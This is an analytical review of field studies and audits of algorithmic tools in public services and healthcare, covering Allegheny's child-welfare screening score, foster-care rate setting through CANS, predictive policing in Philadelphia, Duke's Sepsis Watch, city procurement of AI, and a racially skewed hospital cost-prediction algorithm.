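Each month, an internal analytics team held a meeting about how often staff had overridden the required investigations. None of the interviewees knew of an official limit on overrides, but several believed they had exceeded an acceptable number in some months. One supervisor described going through high-scoring cases with screeners who saw no danger to the child, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some said they occasionally went along with a score against their own judgment. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed only screeners and supervisors, so the analytics team may have seen the meetings' purpose differently.

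Caseworkers had to investigate every case the hotline office passed on, and they sometimes complained to one supervisor when she sent them a high-scoring case against her own judgment. She found these complaints hard to answer because caseworkers do not see the score. The researchers also watched her dismiss a case with a score of 13, partly to avoid adding to the caseworkers' workload. One screener estimated that if the office simply followed the tool, the county would need at least 50 percent more caseworkers.

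The supervisor's position is close to that of the agent in the common agency model. Management could reward or criticise her for following the score, and caseworkers could make her life harder when she did. The office's decisions depended partly on which group she least wanted to upset, although neither group's pressure changed the score a family received.

The override procedure also affected how much disagreement the county could see. Supervisors had to write their reasons for an override, a step the designers had added to make them stop and think. Staff found it tedious, and those who used the form to criticise a score said the replies mostly explained why the score was right. Some stopped giving feedback, and workers thought they disagreed with the tool less often than before. A falling override rate could mean that staff had come to trust the tool, or that they had given up. An early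 statistical study found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the required investigations, but that figure leaves out the cases in which they wanted to override and did not.

Interviews can miss things too. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation. They later watched her switch from dismissing a case to investigating it after she saw a high score. She said "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the level that required an investigation.

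### Keeping the model from the staff

Allegheny published a good deal about the model on its website but deliberately told its own screeners little. Administrators and designers feared that staff who knew how the model worked would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. The fear was reasonable because screeners enter some of the data.

Staff responded by investigating the tool on their own. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool. They also ran it without a relative, ran it again with the relative included, and compared the scores. They learned a fair amount, including that earlier referrals raise the score, but they also drew some wrong conclusions. Many believed that adding people to a report always raised the score, but the model gave a negative weight to the number of children. One screener said that allegations made no difference, then saw a score rise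 after new ones were added. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data.

The secrecy did not clearly prevent gaming either. One worker, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, admitted to holding back in that field if it might raise the score unfairly. Kawakami and colleagues doubt that the policy achieved its aim, and found that it left staff distrustful and less able to use the tool well. They cannot say how much more gaming there would have been if the county had fully explained the model. Greater openness would probably have corrected some of the mistaken beliefs but also made deliberate manipulation easier.

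In its 2024 paper responding to these findings, the county accepted that staff had little idea how the tool calculated scores, and it planned a training module for new staff and individual feedback on overrides. It also argued that staff perceptions differed from the tool's actual effects, citing statistical studies that found better screening decisions and smaller racial gaps. In its plans, the county mostly treats the problem as a lack of understanding. Feedback on overrides might add to the pressure that supervisors described, depending on who gives it and how. The county also raised the possibility of replacing the single score with several for different outcomes, which would at least acknowledge that the people using the tool were interested in more than removal.

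### A needs assessment that also set foster parents' pay

In Allegheny, staff could change a score only in limited ways. At a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin, caseworkers supplied nearly all the data themselves, and the result determined how much money a foster family received.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes a two-year study of this agency, a private non-profit that works under contract to the state. Saxena observed 80 team meetings, and the study also included 20 interviews. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) reported on an earlier eight-month phase. The two papers appear to draw on the same 20 interviews, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

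The agency used a 104-item form called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), which was designed to help professionals share information about a child and plan care. The state also fed the caseworker's ratings into software that recommended mental health services and a level of foster home from 1 to 5, and calculated the foster parents' payment. Caseworkers completed the form within 30 days of a child's arrival and every six months after that, relying mostly on what the foster parents told them. The system was much simpler than Allegheny's, and most of those interviewed did not think of it as an algorithm.

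A child with greater needs takes more time and money to look after, and a standard form seemed to the state a fair way to set the rate. But the rule also meant that rating a child's problems higher brought in more money. Seventeen of the 20 people interviewed readily described CANS as the "rate-setting tool". Supervisors said that foster parents pressed for higher ratings and that caseworkers often gave way.

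Caseworkers inflated the ratings to keep children in good foster homes, not out of greed. These homes were scarce, and a family that could not afford to continue might give the child up. Repeated moves harm children, so caseworkers put keeping the placement ahead of filling in the form accurately. Many also thought the basic rate was too low. They described some foster parents who treated the work as a business and expected $1,500 for the next child because they had received $1,500 for the last one. The honest alternative was to request an exceptional payment, but this needed a supervisor's approval and time that few caseworkers had. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to raise the ratings without attracting attention.

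The payment rule also penalized the foster parents who did the job best, because the payment fell when a child settled down and the ratings improved. One supervisor said some of the most committed families received half as much as families who made no effort.

Because the form also determined a child's services, the altered ratings sent some children to therapy they did not need. A case manager described a child whose therapist kept asking why he was sad, when he was not. The agency's data specialists knew of cases in which payments kept rising, although policymakers had expected costs to fall as children improved. Caseworkers also changed ratings to match whatever type of home had space. A predictive model later trained on these records would partly reflect foster parents' bargaining power and the local supply of beds.

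Money can distort what staff record on the form in more than one direction. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study in which clinical therapists recorded more mental health needs than caseworkers did. Therapists are better trained to spot these needs, but they also earn fees for treating them, while caseworkers have to arrange more appointments for each need they record.

These findings complicate the idea, discussed by Fickinger and colleagues, that people report their preferences more honestly when their choices have real consequences for them. Such consequences encourage honesty only if lying leaves people worse off. The payment rule made exaggeration profitable for foster parents and convenient for caseworkers, and the child had no say.

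The agency's programme director did not accept that this was gaming, and compared CANS to any other government policy, which frontline staff have to fit to real cases: "So we interpret it and bend it however necessary." The director had a point, because the state's rule took no account of the shortage of homes. But the state had also wanted to divide limited money consistently, which it can't do if the rate depends on how hard a foster parent argues.

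Using one form for two purposes created much of this conflict. If the state had set payments another way, caseworkers would have had little reason to inflate a child's problems. Low pay and the shortage of foster homes would still have caused trouble, but they probably would not have distorted the child's mental health record.

Another of the agency's tools moved a conflict from one team to another. The state required caseworkers to complete a checklist of signs that a child over 10 might be a victim of sex trafficking, and to refer the child to a specialist team if they found one serious sign or at least three milder ones. Many caseworkers found the checklist a useful reminder, but they disliked handing over children whose trust they had spent months earning. The state had in effect set a threshold without asking how many cases the specialist team could handle. The specialists, who had received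 no extra staff, said many of the referrals did not need them.

### A tool the agency built for itself

The same caseworkers were far more positive about Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei), a tool the agency developed around trauma-informed care, which looks for the effects of past harm behind a child's present behaviour. The team meets to discuss and score seven areas, including the child's relationships, ability to manage emotions, and sense of identity. 7ei makes no predictions, but supervisors track the scores over time, and a decline leads to a consultation and a plan. In the interviews, 17 of 20 people said that 7ei helped them develop their professional expertise, whereas most said that CANS conflicted with it.

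The scoring was simple, but the support around it was expensive. The agency's leaders paid for continuing training in trauma-informed care and for supervision by clinical specialists, including a nationally known expert. They set up regular meetings where experienced staff worked through cases with newer colleagues. They trained only one member of each team in the scoring rules so that the others could concentrate on the discussion. This mattered because most case managers left within two years.

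The leaders also refused to combine the seven scores into one index. They told the researchers that staff are more likely to manipulate an assessment when it is tied to a single measure. The leaders had presumably learned this from CANS.

Saxena and Guha lean towards the view that staff will accept a tool if it fits their professional training and their leaders invest in it, and they may well be correct. But unlike CANS, 7ei did not affect any family's income, so nobody had much reason to fight over the scores. With only one agency to observe, the researchers could not separate the effect of the training from the effect of having no money at stake. The 2021 paper mentions a separate study that linked 7ei to more stable placements, but the ethnography did not measure the tool's effect on children.

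The investment also had limits. Eleven of the 20 said that 7ei added to an already heavy workload, and they still had to complete CANS because the law required it. The agency's own staff had reached agreement, but courts and district attorneys had the most power over whether a child went home, and they could ignore the team's conclusions.

### Officers and the predicted squares

Police managers have often hoped that software would be more objective and efficient than officers' judgment. Brayne and Christin examined such hopes in *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), using fieldwork in an urban police department and a criminal court. They found similar resistance in both places. Police and legal professionals feared that the software would make their skills less valuable and help managers watch them. Some dragged their feet, and some obscured the data that the systems relied on.

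Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive software moves discretion to less visible parts of an organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone to account. The Allegheny worker who held back when entering allegations is a small example. Others can question a supervisor's override because it leaves a written reason, but they can't easily tell a cautious entry from any other.

*Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, 2019) examines how officers responded to such software during a randomised experiment in Philadelphia. The police department's leaders had proposed the experiment, which ran from June 2015 to January 2016. For each shift, a program called HunchLab marked three 500-foot squares in each district where it predicted crime. In some districts, officers only heard about the squares at roll call. Other districts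 assigned a marked or unmarked car to the squares, and a control group patrolled as usual. Researchers rode in the assigned cars for just over 100 eight-hour shifts, and the paper analyses their notes.

Many officers thought the predictions were poor. One pair complained that the program had missed a homicide by a block and then did not move the square, even though, as they knew, shootings often lead to retaliation nearby. They had also spent three nights in a row in roughly the same places without seeing any violence. Others thought no computer could predict crime. But officers also wanted the software to work better, and sometimes these were the same officers, so the objections were not entirely consistent.

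Besides problems with accuracy, the project had too few cars. A car assigned to a square was unavailable for most calls elsewhere, and the department had supplied no extras. Officers listened to calls about guns and fights while circling quiet streets, and some became angrier with each call they could not take. They felt they were letting down colleagues who might be in danger. One supervisor, struggling to find a car for the squares, said senior officers had promised vehicles and overtime that never came. Another officer said they hated the project, but that "it wouldn't be so bad" with enough staff and cars.

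One problem was the experiment's design. The squares were so small that even a good forecast would rarely have put an officer at the scene of a crime, and the researchers knew of no case in which it did. Some of the anger came from a misunderstanding, because officers could leave a square to back up a colleague who asked for help, but many did not realise this at first. The shortage of cars would have hurt any new patrol scheme. Apart from these problems, the experiment's planners and many officers disagreed about what patrol is for. The planners wanted officers to deter crime by being present in certain places, while many officers thought their first duty was to answer calls and protect each other.

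The officers' attitude to ordinary crime maps suggests that control also mattered to them. They accepted the department's maps, which used the same crime data as HunchLab. With the maps, officers could see where crimes had happened and decide for themselves what to do, whereas HunchLab's squares came with an assignment. Ratcliffe and colleagues also suggest that officers may have minded the maps less because they weren't presented as predictions. The field notes aren't enough to establish which difference mattered more.

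Some officers liked the assignments. One, who had worked in her district for years, was surprised to find herself on streets she had never patrolled. Others used the quiet hours to talk to residents and pick up information. A department could get the same benefits without accurate predictions by sending officers to random quiet streets.

The researchers chose the shifts at random, so the notes are less selective than those from most fieldwork. But 79 of the 101 sets of notes come from the property-crime phase, and some districts received more visits than others. The observers also belonged to the team running the experiment, and the department was already tired of being studied. Officers may have complained more freely because the observers could pass the message on, or held back for the same reason.

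The ride-alongs also help in interpreting the experiment's crime figures. If officers who resent an assignment do it half-heartedly, a disappointing result may reflect their resistance as much as the quality of the forecasts. A police chief who looked only at the results could replace the software and run into the same resistance.

### Nurses between an alert and a doctor

Sepsis Watch, a tool used in Duke University's hospitals, also clashed with professional habits, but it stayed in use, largely because nurses worked to make it acceptable. It uses deep learning to estimate which emergency patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection that doctors can treat but often find hard to recognise early. Sendak, a member of the team that developed it, has described how the health system's leaders brought together statisticians, data scientists, engineers and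 clinicians in 2016 to work on the problem.

According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch* page, the team spent the months before the launch on 5 November 2018 working out the procedure with rapid response nurses, who were based in the cardiac intensive care unit. These nurses would review the patients the system flagged and pass on warnings to doctors in the emergency department.

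This arrangement went against the usual lines of authority. Diagnosis is traditionally a doctor's job, but here a nurse from another unit was suggesting a diagnosis for a patient she was not treating. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a magazine article about the project, reports that doctors sometimes responded with indifference or suspicion. When they asked why the system had flagged a patient, the nurse Dina Sarro said, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Whatever part status played in the doctors' reaction, a doctor who has to decide on treatment has good reason to ask what a warning is based on.

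*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) calls the nurses' response "repair work". It argues that a new system breaks existing habits and relationships, which somebody has to mend or replace before the system can do its job. According to *Disruption and Repair*, a talk organised by the report's publisher, Data & Society, the nurses drew on what they knew about their colleagues' schedules. They also developed new routines that made the warnings easier for doctors to accept. This work changed how a warning reached the person with the authority to act on it, but left the model unchanged.

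Elish (2018) reports about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation, carried out in collaboration with the team building the tool. She also co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) with the tool's developers. Her closeness to the project gave her access that an outsider might not have had, and may have made her more sympathetic to it. Still, her main finding is not especially flattering to the developers, since it credits much of the tool's acceptance to people who did not build it.

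Duke was still using Sepsis Watch when the magazine article appeared, and the article gives much of the credit to Sarro and her fellow nurses. Its continued use does not show how many patients the system saved, or what else the nurses would have done with the time. Another hospital might not be able to repeat the arrangement. It could obtain the same model and still have nobody with the standing, contacts and spare time to persuade a sceptical doctor to look at a patient again.

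## Interviews with leaders, buyers and lawyers

Call screeners in Allegheny County and patrol officers in Philadelphia worked with targets and rules that others had chosen. Researchers have also interviewed people who make such choices, including agency directors, developers, managers and purchasing staff. These interviews reveal disagreements and compromises that rarely appear in public documents. But people may make their own decisions sound more orderly than they were, and an agency with something to hide can decline to take part.

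### Disagreement among leaders

For *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 people at three American public agencies: six leaders, six researchers or developers, and four frontline workers or their managers. Most of the leaders and developers wanted their agency to use more AI, but a single senior opponent could stop a project. One agency built a tool to support frontline decisions but never used it because a director objected. The director had been a teenage parent from a minority group, had dealt with child services at that time, and doubted that the tool would have helped. The leader who told the story thought this was a mistake, because the tool would have rated the family as extremely low risk. The leader was assuming that the tool would have been right about the family and that staff would have followed it, and the director's own account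 is missing.

A researcher at one of the agencies objected to the choice of outcomes the models predicted. In this person's experience, agencies choose outcomes that matter to the agency, such as federal performance measures, over outcomes that matter to the people they serve. Colleagues were tired of hearing the researcher complain, "This seems to be all about us." Allegheny's screeners had similar doubts about predicting removal from home. Unlike them, the researcher worked alongside the developers, but still had little influence over what the models predicted.

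Kawakami and colleagues wrote to 19 agencies, but only three took part. The researchers suspect that these three had thought harder about responsible AI than most, and that the people who volunteered were especially keen to improve their agency's practices. If so, internal critics may be rarer at other agencies, or less willing to speak.

### What leaders make of staff objections

Leaders and developers often talked about having to "convince" frontline staff. They attributed staff objections to fear of losing jobs, lack of technical knowledge, or ideas from popular media. One developer hoped to reduce the distrust by applying the same accuracy and fairness measures to human decisions, to show staff that their own way of deciding was also a kind of algorithm.

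The frontline workers gave different reasons. One pointed out that a model depends on data that somebody has to enter consistently and check. This worker had heard managers say that using a tool only meant pushing a button, and thought they did not understand how such small tasks add up. At another agency, a researcher had warned that a tool would create extra data entry. Someone suggested filling in the fields automatically, but the developers could not do this because they did not control the record system. In that case the worry about workload was correct, and a better explanation of machine learning would not have removed it.

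Some staff may well fear for their jobs too. The frontline participants seem to have come from a single agency, so leaders at the other two were describing staff the researchers had not interviewed. The interviews are good evidence that leaders can misread objections, but they cannot show how often they do.

Staff who did take part in development joined late. At a couple of agencies, frontline managers checked whether the most heavily weighted variables made sense, and frontline workers tried out tools that were nearly finished. They wanted a say in what the model should predict and whether staff could depart from it, but felt they had none. One worker said that colleagues in a pilot were going through the motions. They may have lacked time, worried about insulting the developers, or not known what kind of feedback was wanted. The developers could easily have mistaken their silence for approval.

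### How a manager's aim becomes a prediction

In CRISP-DM, a widely used guide to data mining, teams first understand the business aim and then convert it into a data problem. Passi and Barocas found these steps harder to separate at CarCorp, a company that sold car dealers the details of people seeking loans. CarCorp could not obtain exact credit scores without each person's consent, which people had no reason to give because the company did not make loans. Dealers had little incentive to report whom they had approved. Legislators and dealers therefore helped shape the target without taking part in the project.

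When the project failed, its members disagreed about why. A data scientist blamed the data, while a business analyst thought that colleagues had expected "magic" and that people have bad credit for thousands of reasons the company could not record. Passi and Barocas notice that the analyst was now explaining why the model could not separate people with scores just above 500 from those just below it, and no longer mentioned the original aim of producing leads that dealers valued. They saw similar dynamics in other projects at the parent company, but chose this one because it showed them especially clearly.

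Managers also influence which kind of model developers build. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who worked on predictive models for public bodies in five countries outside the United States. Modellers at two tax agencies could have built more complex systems but often chose simpler ones because they had to explain them to the colleagues who would use them. A contractor scoring gang members' risk of knife crime started with 18,000 variables and finished with eight. The contractor and the police had agreed beforehand that about 75 percent accuracy would be enough, which left room to make the model easier to understand. The contractor also built versions with and without sensitive variables, compared their performance, and let the police choose, leaving the value judgment to the client, as with the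 error costs in Philadelphia.

Clients did not always judge models well. An analyst at a tax agency found that people lost faith in a model that left out their favourite warning signs, even before they had looked at its results. A police modeller forecast road accidents, which are so rare that a model can be almost perfectly accurate without being useful. If 100 out of a million records involve an accident, a model that never predicts one is right 99.99 percent of the time. The forecast's apparent accuracy of nearly 100 percent impressed senior managers, although only one in five of the accidents it predicted took place. The modeller found that they understood the result better as a one-in-five chance of an accident tomorrow.

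Some modellers had to settle ethical questions themselves. A senior academic asked a modeller at a justice ministry why the ministry's reoffending model left out race when race was so predictive. The modeller regarded leaving it out as an ethical decision. The model was trained on convictions, so if courts convict members of some groups more readily, race would help it predict who gets convicted but not who commits crimes.

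Veale and colleagues took notes instead of recording the interviews, because many public bodies forbid recording and officials may speak less freely when recorded. Readers therefore have to rely on the interviewer's notes. The interviews date from late 2016, when public bodies were using older kinds of model, though the need to satisfy a sceptical manager has probably changed less than the technology.

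### When lawyers get involved

*Ethical Considerations in Algorithm Construction* (Coron and Porcher, 2026) describes how data scientists, human resources (HR) staff and lawyers worked on two systems at a large French telecommunications company in 2016 and 2017. One system suggested online training courses to employees. The other ranked job applicants' CVs, and the company received more than 100,000 CVs a year.

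The data scientists wanted as much data as possible because they could not tell in advance which variables would be useful. The lawyers wanted the team to list and justify its data before building anything. They disagreed most sharply about variables such as gender. The lawyers wanted to leave gender out to prevent direct discrimination, while the data scientists argued that including it could help them correct bias in the data. Without gender data, a model can still penalise women through related details, such as a career break, and the company cannot measure this without knowing which people are women. But if gender is included, the model may use it unlawfully. HR staff and the lawyers made the final decision to exclude gender and collect as little data as possible, so the data scientists had to find methods that worked with what was left.

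HR staff also insisted on methods that they could explain to recruiters and employees, even if those methods performed somewhat worse. The CV system therefore compared the words in an application with those in the job advertisement. A data scientist tested it by comparing its top 20 CVs with the 20 that recruiters had picked, and found an 84 percent match. This test treated the recruiters' judgment as correct, so a system that copied their prejudices would have done well on it. The data scientist who worked on the training system thought that people should learn something new from a good recommendation, but a test of agreement would count such a recommendation as an error.

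The groups also disagreed about who should answer for mistakes. The data scientists said that users were responsible, since they were free to ignore the results. The lawyers cared more about what went into the system, because the company could face a claim of discrimination. Nobody told applicants that software was ranking them, and they had no part in the negotiation, which was partly about how to treat them fairly. One data scientist said the only concern about applicants was avoiding discrimination in case one of them appealed.

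One of the authors managed the training project while covertly studying her colleagues. This gave her access to more than 230 internal documents, including minutes of meetings that outsiders seldom see. But the only formal interviews were with two data scientists, so the views of the lawyers and HR staff come from documents and her own observations. Coron and Porcher warn against drawing general conclusions from a single company.

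Interviewees at the American agencies mostly described lawyers as people to consult or avoid. Frontline workers told Kawakami and colleagues that attorneys might use a low risk score in court to argue for returning children to a home that staff considered dangerous. Some leaders and developers had received legal advice not to build a new tool, because it would produce information that someone could use against the agency in a lawsuit. One participant described adding a note to each score explaining what it did and did not mean, though the agency could do little to stop attorneys from ignoring the note.

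Several participants wanted to consult lawyers earlier, because their dealings with the legal system had often begun with a lawsuit. One leader preferred to avoid lawyers, saying, "They only consider the risks and not the benefits". Kawakami and colleagues interviewed no lawyers, who might reply that they will have to defend the tool. Avoiding lawyers is also risky, because a legal objection is harder to deal with once staff rely on a system.

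### Who has a say when a city buys AI

Many institutions buy their AI systems, so much of the bargaining is between the institution and a vendor. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves, and all seven bought it under the same rules that apply to pencils and school buses.

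A competitive purchase usually has six steps, although some cities skip some of them. A department first decides what it wants AI to do. It then works with purchasing specialists to publish a request for proposals, which describes the city's needs and invites vendors to respond. A group of employees scores the responses. In one city, ten evaluators gave each proposal between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for live demonstrations. Purchasing staff and lawyers negotiate a contract with the winner, often starting from one side's standard terms. In some cities the council must approve the contract, which gives elected members and the public a chance to object. Finally, someone has to check that the system works, but employees disagreed about whether this was the city's job or the vendor's.

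The power of technology staff varied widely between cities. One city required every employee to request an IT review before buying software. In another, departments such as the police and the public schools could buy their own without consulting IT. The council might formally approve a contract in one place, while a police department could make the whole decision in another.

The questions reviewers asked also affected the outcome. IT reviews typically covered security, ease of use, ease of installation and compatibility with existing systems. These questions suit ordinary software, which buyers can usually assume does what its makers intended, but reviewers could not use them to tell whether a model predicts the outcome the city cares about, or whether a model trained elsewhere will work on local data. When one city bought a chatbot, the risk of false answers was "not part of the conversation"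 with the vendor.

Employees found cost easier to discuss than validity, which takes expertise to judge. They saw themselves as responsible for taxpayers' money, and several had turned down AI products because they were too expensive. One privacy specialist's department asked vendors for a model's R-squared, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome the model accounts for, but could not say what value would be good enough. Cities that had privacy programmes asked more about where training data came from and whether people had consented to its use. Employees of cities without privacy or surveillance policies spoke more positively about AI for policing.

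### Tools that skip the process

In many cities, employees can make small purchases with a government card, without competitive bidding. A purchasing director explained that price limits help the city concentrate on its riskiest projects. This treats price as a proxy for risk, which works badly for AI. One employee used a transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information and confidential government business to its vendor. A price-based review would have missed the tool because it was free.

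Donated software can also avoid review. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how police in New Orleans used software from the data company Palantir to help decide where to send officers. Because Palantir donated the software, the agreement did not trigger the usual checks, such as debate and approval by the city council. Key officials and council members did not know about the arrangement, which became public in 2018. But an IT manager in one of the seven cities said that even donations there go through central purchasing, with a contract and a description of the work.

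Cities can also "piggyback" on another government's contract, often without renegotiating its terms. Or a vendor may add AI features to software the city already uses, so nobody at the city separately decides to buy AI. One employee believed that their city had never bought AI, while colleagues said it had.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI tools reach cities outside formal competition. The interviews make this plausible but cannot establish the proportion, because the researchers did not count purchases and the employees did not know about all of them.

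### Signing before testing

Cities generally had to sign a contract before the vendor gave them access to the system, so they had to negotiate protection against problems they had not yet seen. Several employees regretted the terms after harms appeared. One city struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract covered only five support calls.

CarCorp's data scientists faced a similar problem when they considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian. They could not tell whether the data would improve their model without buying it first, so they decided not to buy it. A city can also turn down a vendor, but this becomes harder once its departments rely on the vendor's product.

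One city used a tool that rated the condition of its roads. A council member noticed that the scores directed investment towards some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. When the city asked for an explanation, the vendor replied, "We cannot share that information with you because it's proprietary." There may have been a good reason for the pattern, such as heavier traffic, or the vendor may have used poor data or a badly chosen target, but the city could not find out which. The city had formal authority over road repairs, but the vendor withheld information it needed to use that authority well.

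Officials told Kawakami and colleagues that it was hard to know what to demand in a contract before a tool existed. If they demanded too much, a vendor could refuse to sign and sell to a less demanding customer. One official suggested making vendors partly liable in lawsuits over their tools, which would give vendors a financial reason to prevent harm but might also raise prices. Neither team interviewed vendors, who would probably say that their trade secrets are valuable and that special terms for each city cost money.

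### Purchasing as policymaking

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that agencies often make policy through such purchases without recognising it. Their main example is COMPAS, software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, which Wisconsin courts consider in sentencing. The state's supreme court bars judges from using gender as a sentencing factor. Yet even after that court heard a defendant's challenge, nobody could establish how the software used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had deliberated about how it should, and conclude that the state left the decision to the vendor.

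They trace the problem to the purpose of purchasing law, which is mainly to regulate price, competition and fair bidding. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. American agencies that make policy through regulations generally have to notify the public, invite comments and give reasons, but contracts are largely exempt. An agency can therefore buy a product with a built-in judgment about false alarms and missed cases without ever explaining that judgment.

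Mulligan and Bamberger also cite an earlier study that requested public records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how they would measure success. Officials may have discussed these things without writing them down, but then the public cannot check what they decided. An institution can also be open with the public but not with its own staff, as Allegheny County was when it deliberately told its screeners little about the model.

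The proposed remedy is to treat such choices as policy, with public involvement, stated reasons and help from shared teams of government technology experts. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* notes that Mulligan and Bamberger do not want this for every technology purchase. Even so, the extra requirements might encourage more city employees to avoid competitive purchasing. Many of those whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed already found it cumbersome and used other routes.

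### AI reviews and shared templates

Three of the seven cities in those interviews had added a separate AI review, in which IT specialists assess a tool before anyone acquires it. Because the review does not depend on the formal purchasing process, it can cover free and cheap products. Some cities use it to sort tools by risk, then require rules for use, public reporting or regular monitoring for the riskiest ones. Reviewers have to find out about a tool before they can assess it, and this was easiest in a city that already sent its purchases through one central system.

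Cities also borrowed from the Government AI Coalition (GovAI), a network of public agencies that began in San José, California, and launched publicly in March 2024 with more than 150 members. Vendors use its AI FactSheet to report what data they trained a system on, how they tested it and how well it performed. Its Vendor Agreement contains contract terms requiring vendors to plan for incidents, fix problems and let the government audit the system. Most of the cities planned to adopt only the parts that mattered most to them.

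These templates help staff who do not know what to ask, but they cannot make a vendor answer. Vendors often cited intellectual property when they declined to complete the FactSheet, and some would not report accuracy by demographic group. The contract terms do not apply when an employee buys a tool by card or obtains it through another government's agreement. It is also unclear how much such terms achieve once both sides have signed. In an abstract for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), Giulia Cusenza says the question of whether procurement contracts deliver on their promise has been largely overlooked.

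National rules affected the cities only indirectly. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a memo on how federal agencies should buy AI, and some city employees drew on it for their own plans. The Trump administration revoked the memo in 2025. It had never bound cities, so revoking it did not change who could approve or block a city's purchase.

The interviews ended in June 2024, when these reviews were new, so the cities may have changed them since. Johnson and colleagues found participants through professional contacts, who then introduced them to others. This helped officials speak openly, but ten of the 19 worked in cities of more than 500,000 people, and smaller cities have fewer specialists and may examine AI less closely. Hoda Heidari co-wrote both this study and the 2023 study of three agencies, so the studies' agreement about uncooperative vendors is not fully independent. Both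 teams kept the places anonymous, so the agreement could even partly reflect the same city.

A city's AI standards have more effect when reviewers can refuse a purchase. In one city where the council had made AI reviews compulsory, an IT director turned down a product after the vendor said that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could object to a purchase but not block it, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendors had failed to meet the city's standards.

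## Audits of what systems were built to optimise

The city whose road scores favoured wealthy neighbourhoods could not find out why, because the vendor would not explain them. Researchers who obtain a system's inputs, outputs and later outcomes can infer its goal from the pattern of what it gets right and wrong. Such an audit can show whose goal a design serves, but not whether anyone intended this, because a target that the finance office fought for produces the same scores as one that nobody thought about.

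### A hospital score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial software to choose the patients. The industry estimates that these tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

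The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and, unusually for outsiders, had access to the algorithm's input data, scores and target, and to data on patients' later health. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

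The researchers first compared Black and White patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results also showed worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia among Black patients at the same score. To measure the effect on admission, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

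The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It looked fair by that measure, since at the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will rank Black patients below equally sick White patients.

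Finally, the researchers changed only the prediction target. They trained three models on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. One model predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic illnesses that would flare up. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

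| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

If a hospital had switched its system's target from total cost to chronic illness, the patients selected for help would have accounted for somewhat less of the spending and somewhat more of the illness. Who got help would have changed much more, with the share of Black patients nearly doubling.

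The doctors' discretion did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had drawn the same number of patients at random from each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9 percent. Doctors may have considered other factors, such as whether a patient was eligible, but a hospital could not have relied on them to make up for a poor target.

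### A win for finance or an unexamined proxy

This could be read as the finance office's priorities prevailing over the clinicians'. The patients were in risk-based contracts, under which a hospital can gain or lose money depending on what their care costs, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme existed partly to save money. *Introducing the Team Card*, a paper on governing medical AI, describes the underlying choice as one between reducing costs and increasing access to care.

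The audit's figures make that reading less convincing. Care-management programmes save money by preventing crises, but they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A finance office looking for savings should therefore have wanted a model that predicted avoidable cost. That model caught more of the avoidable spending than the total-cost model did, so total cost wasn't the best target even for finance. The avoidable-cost model also selected 50% more Black patients.

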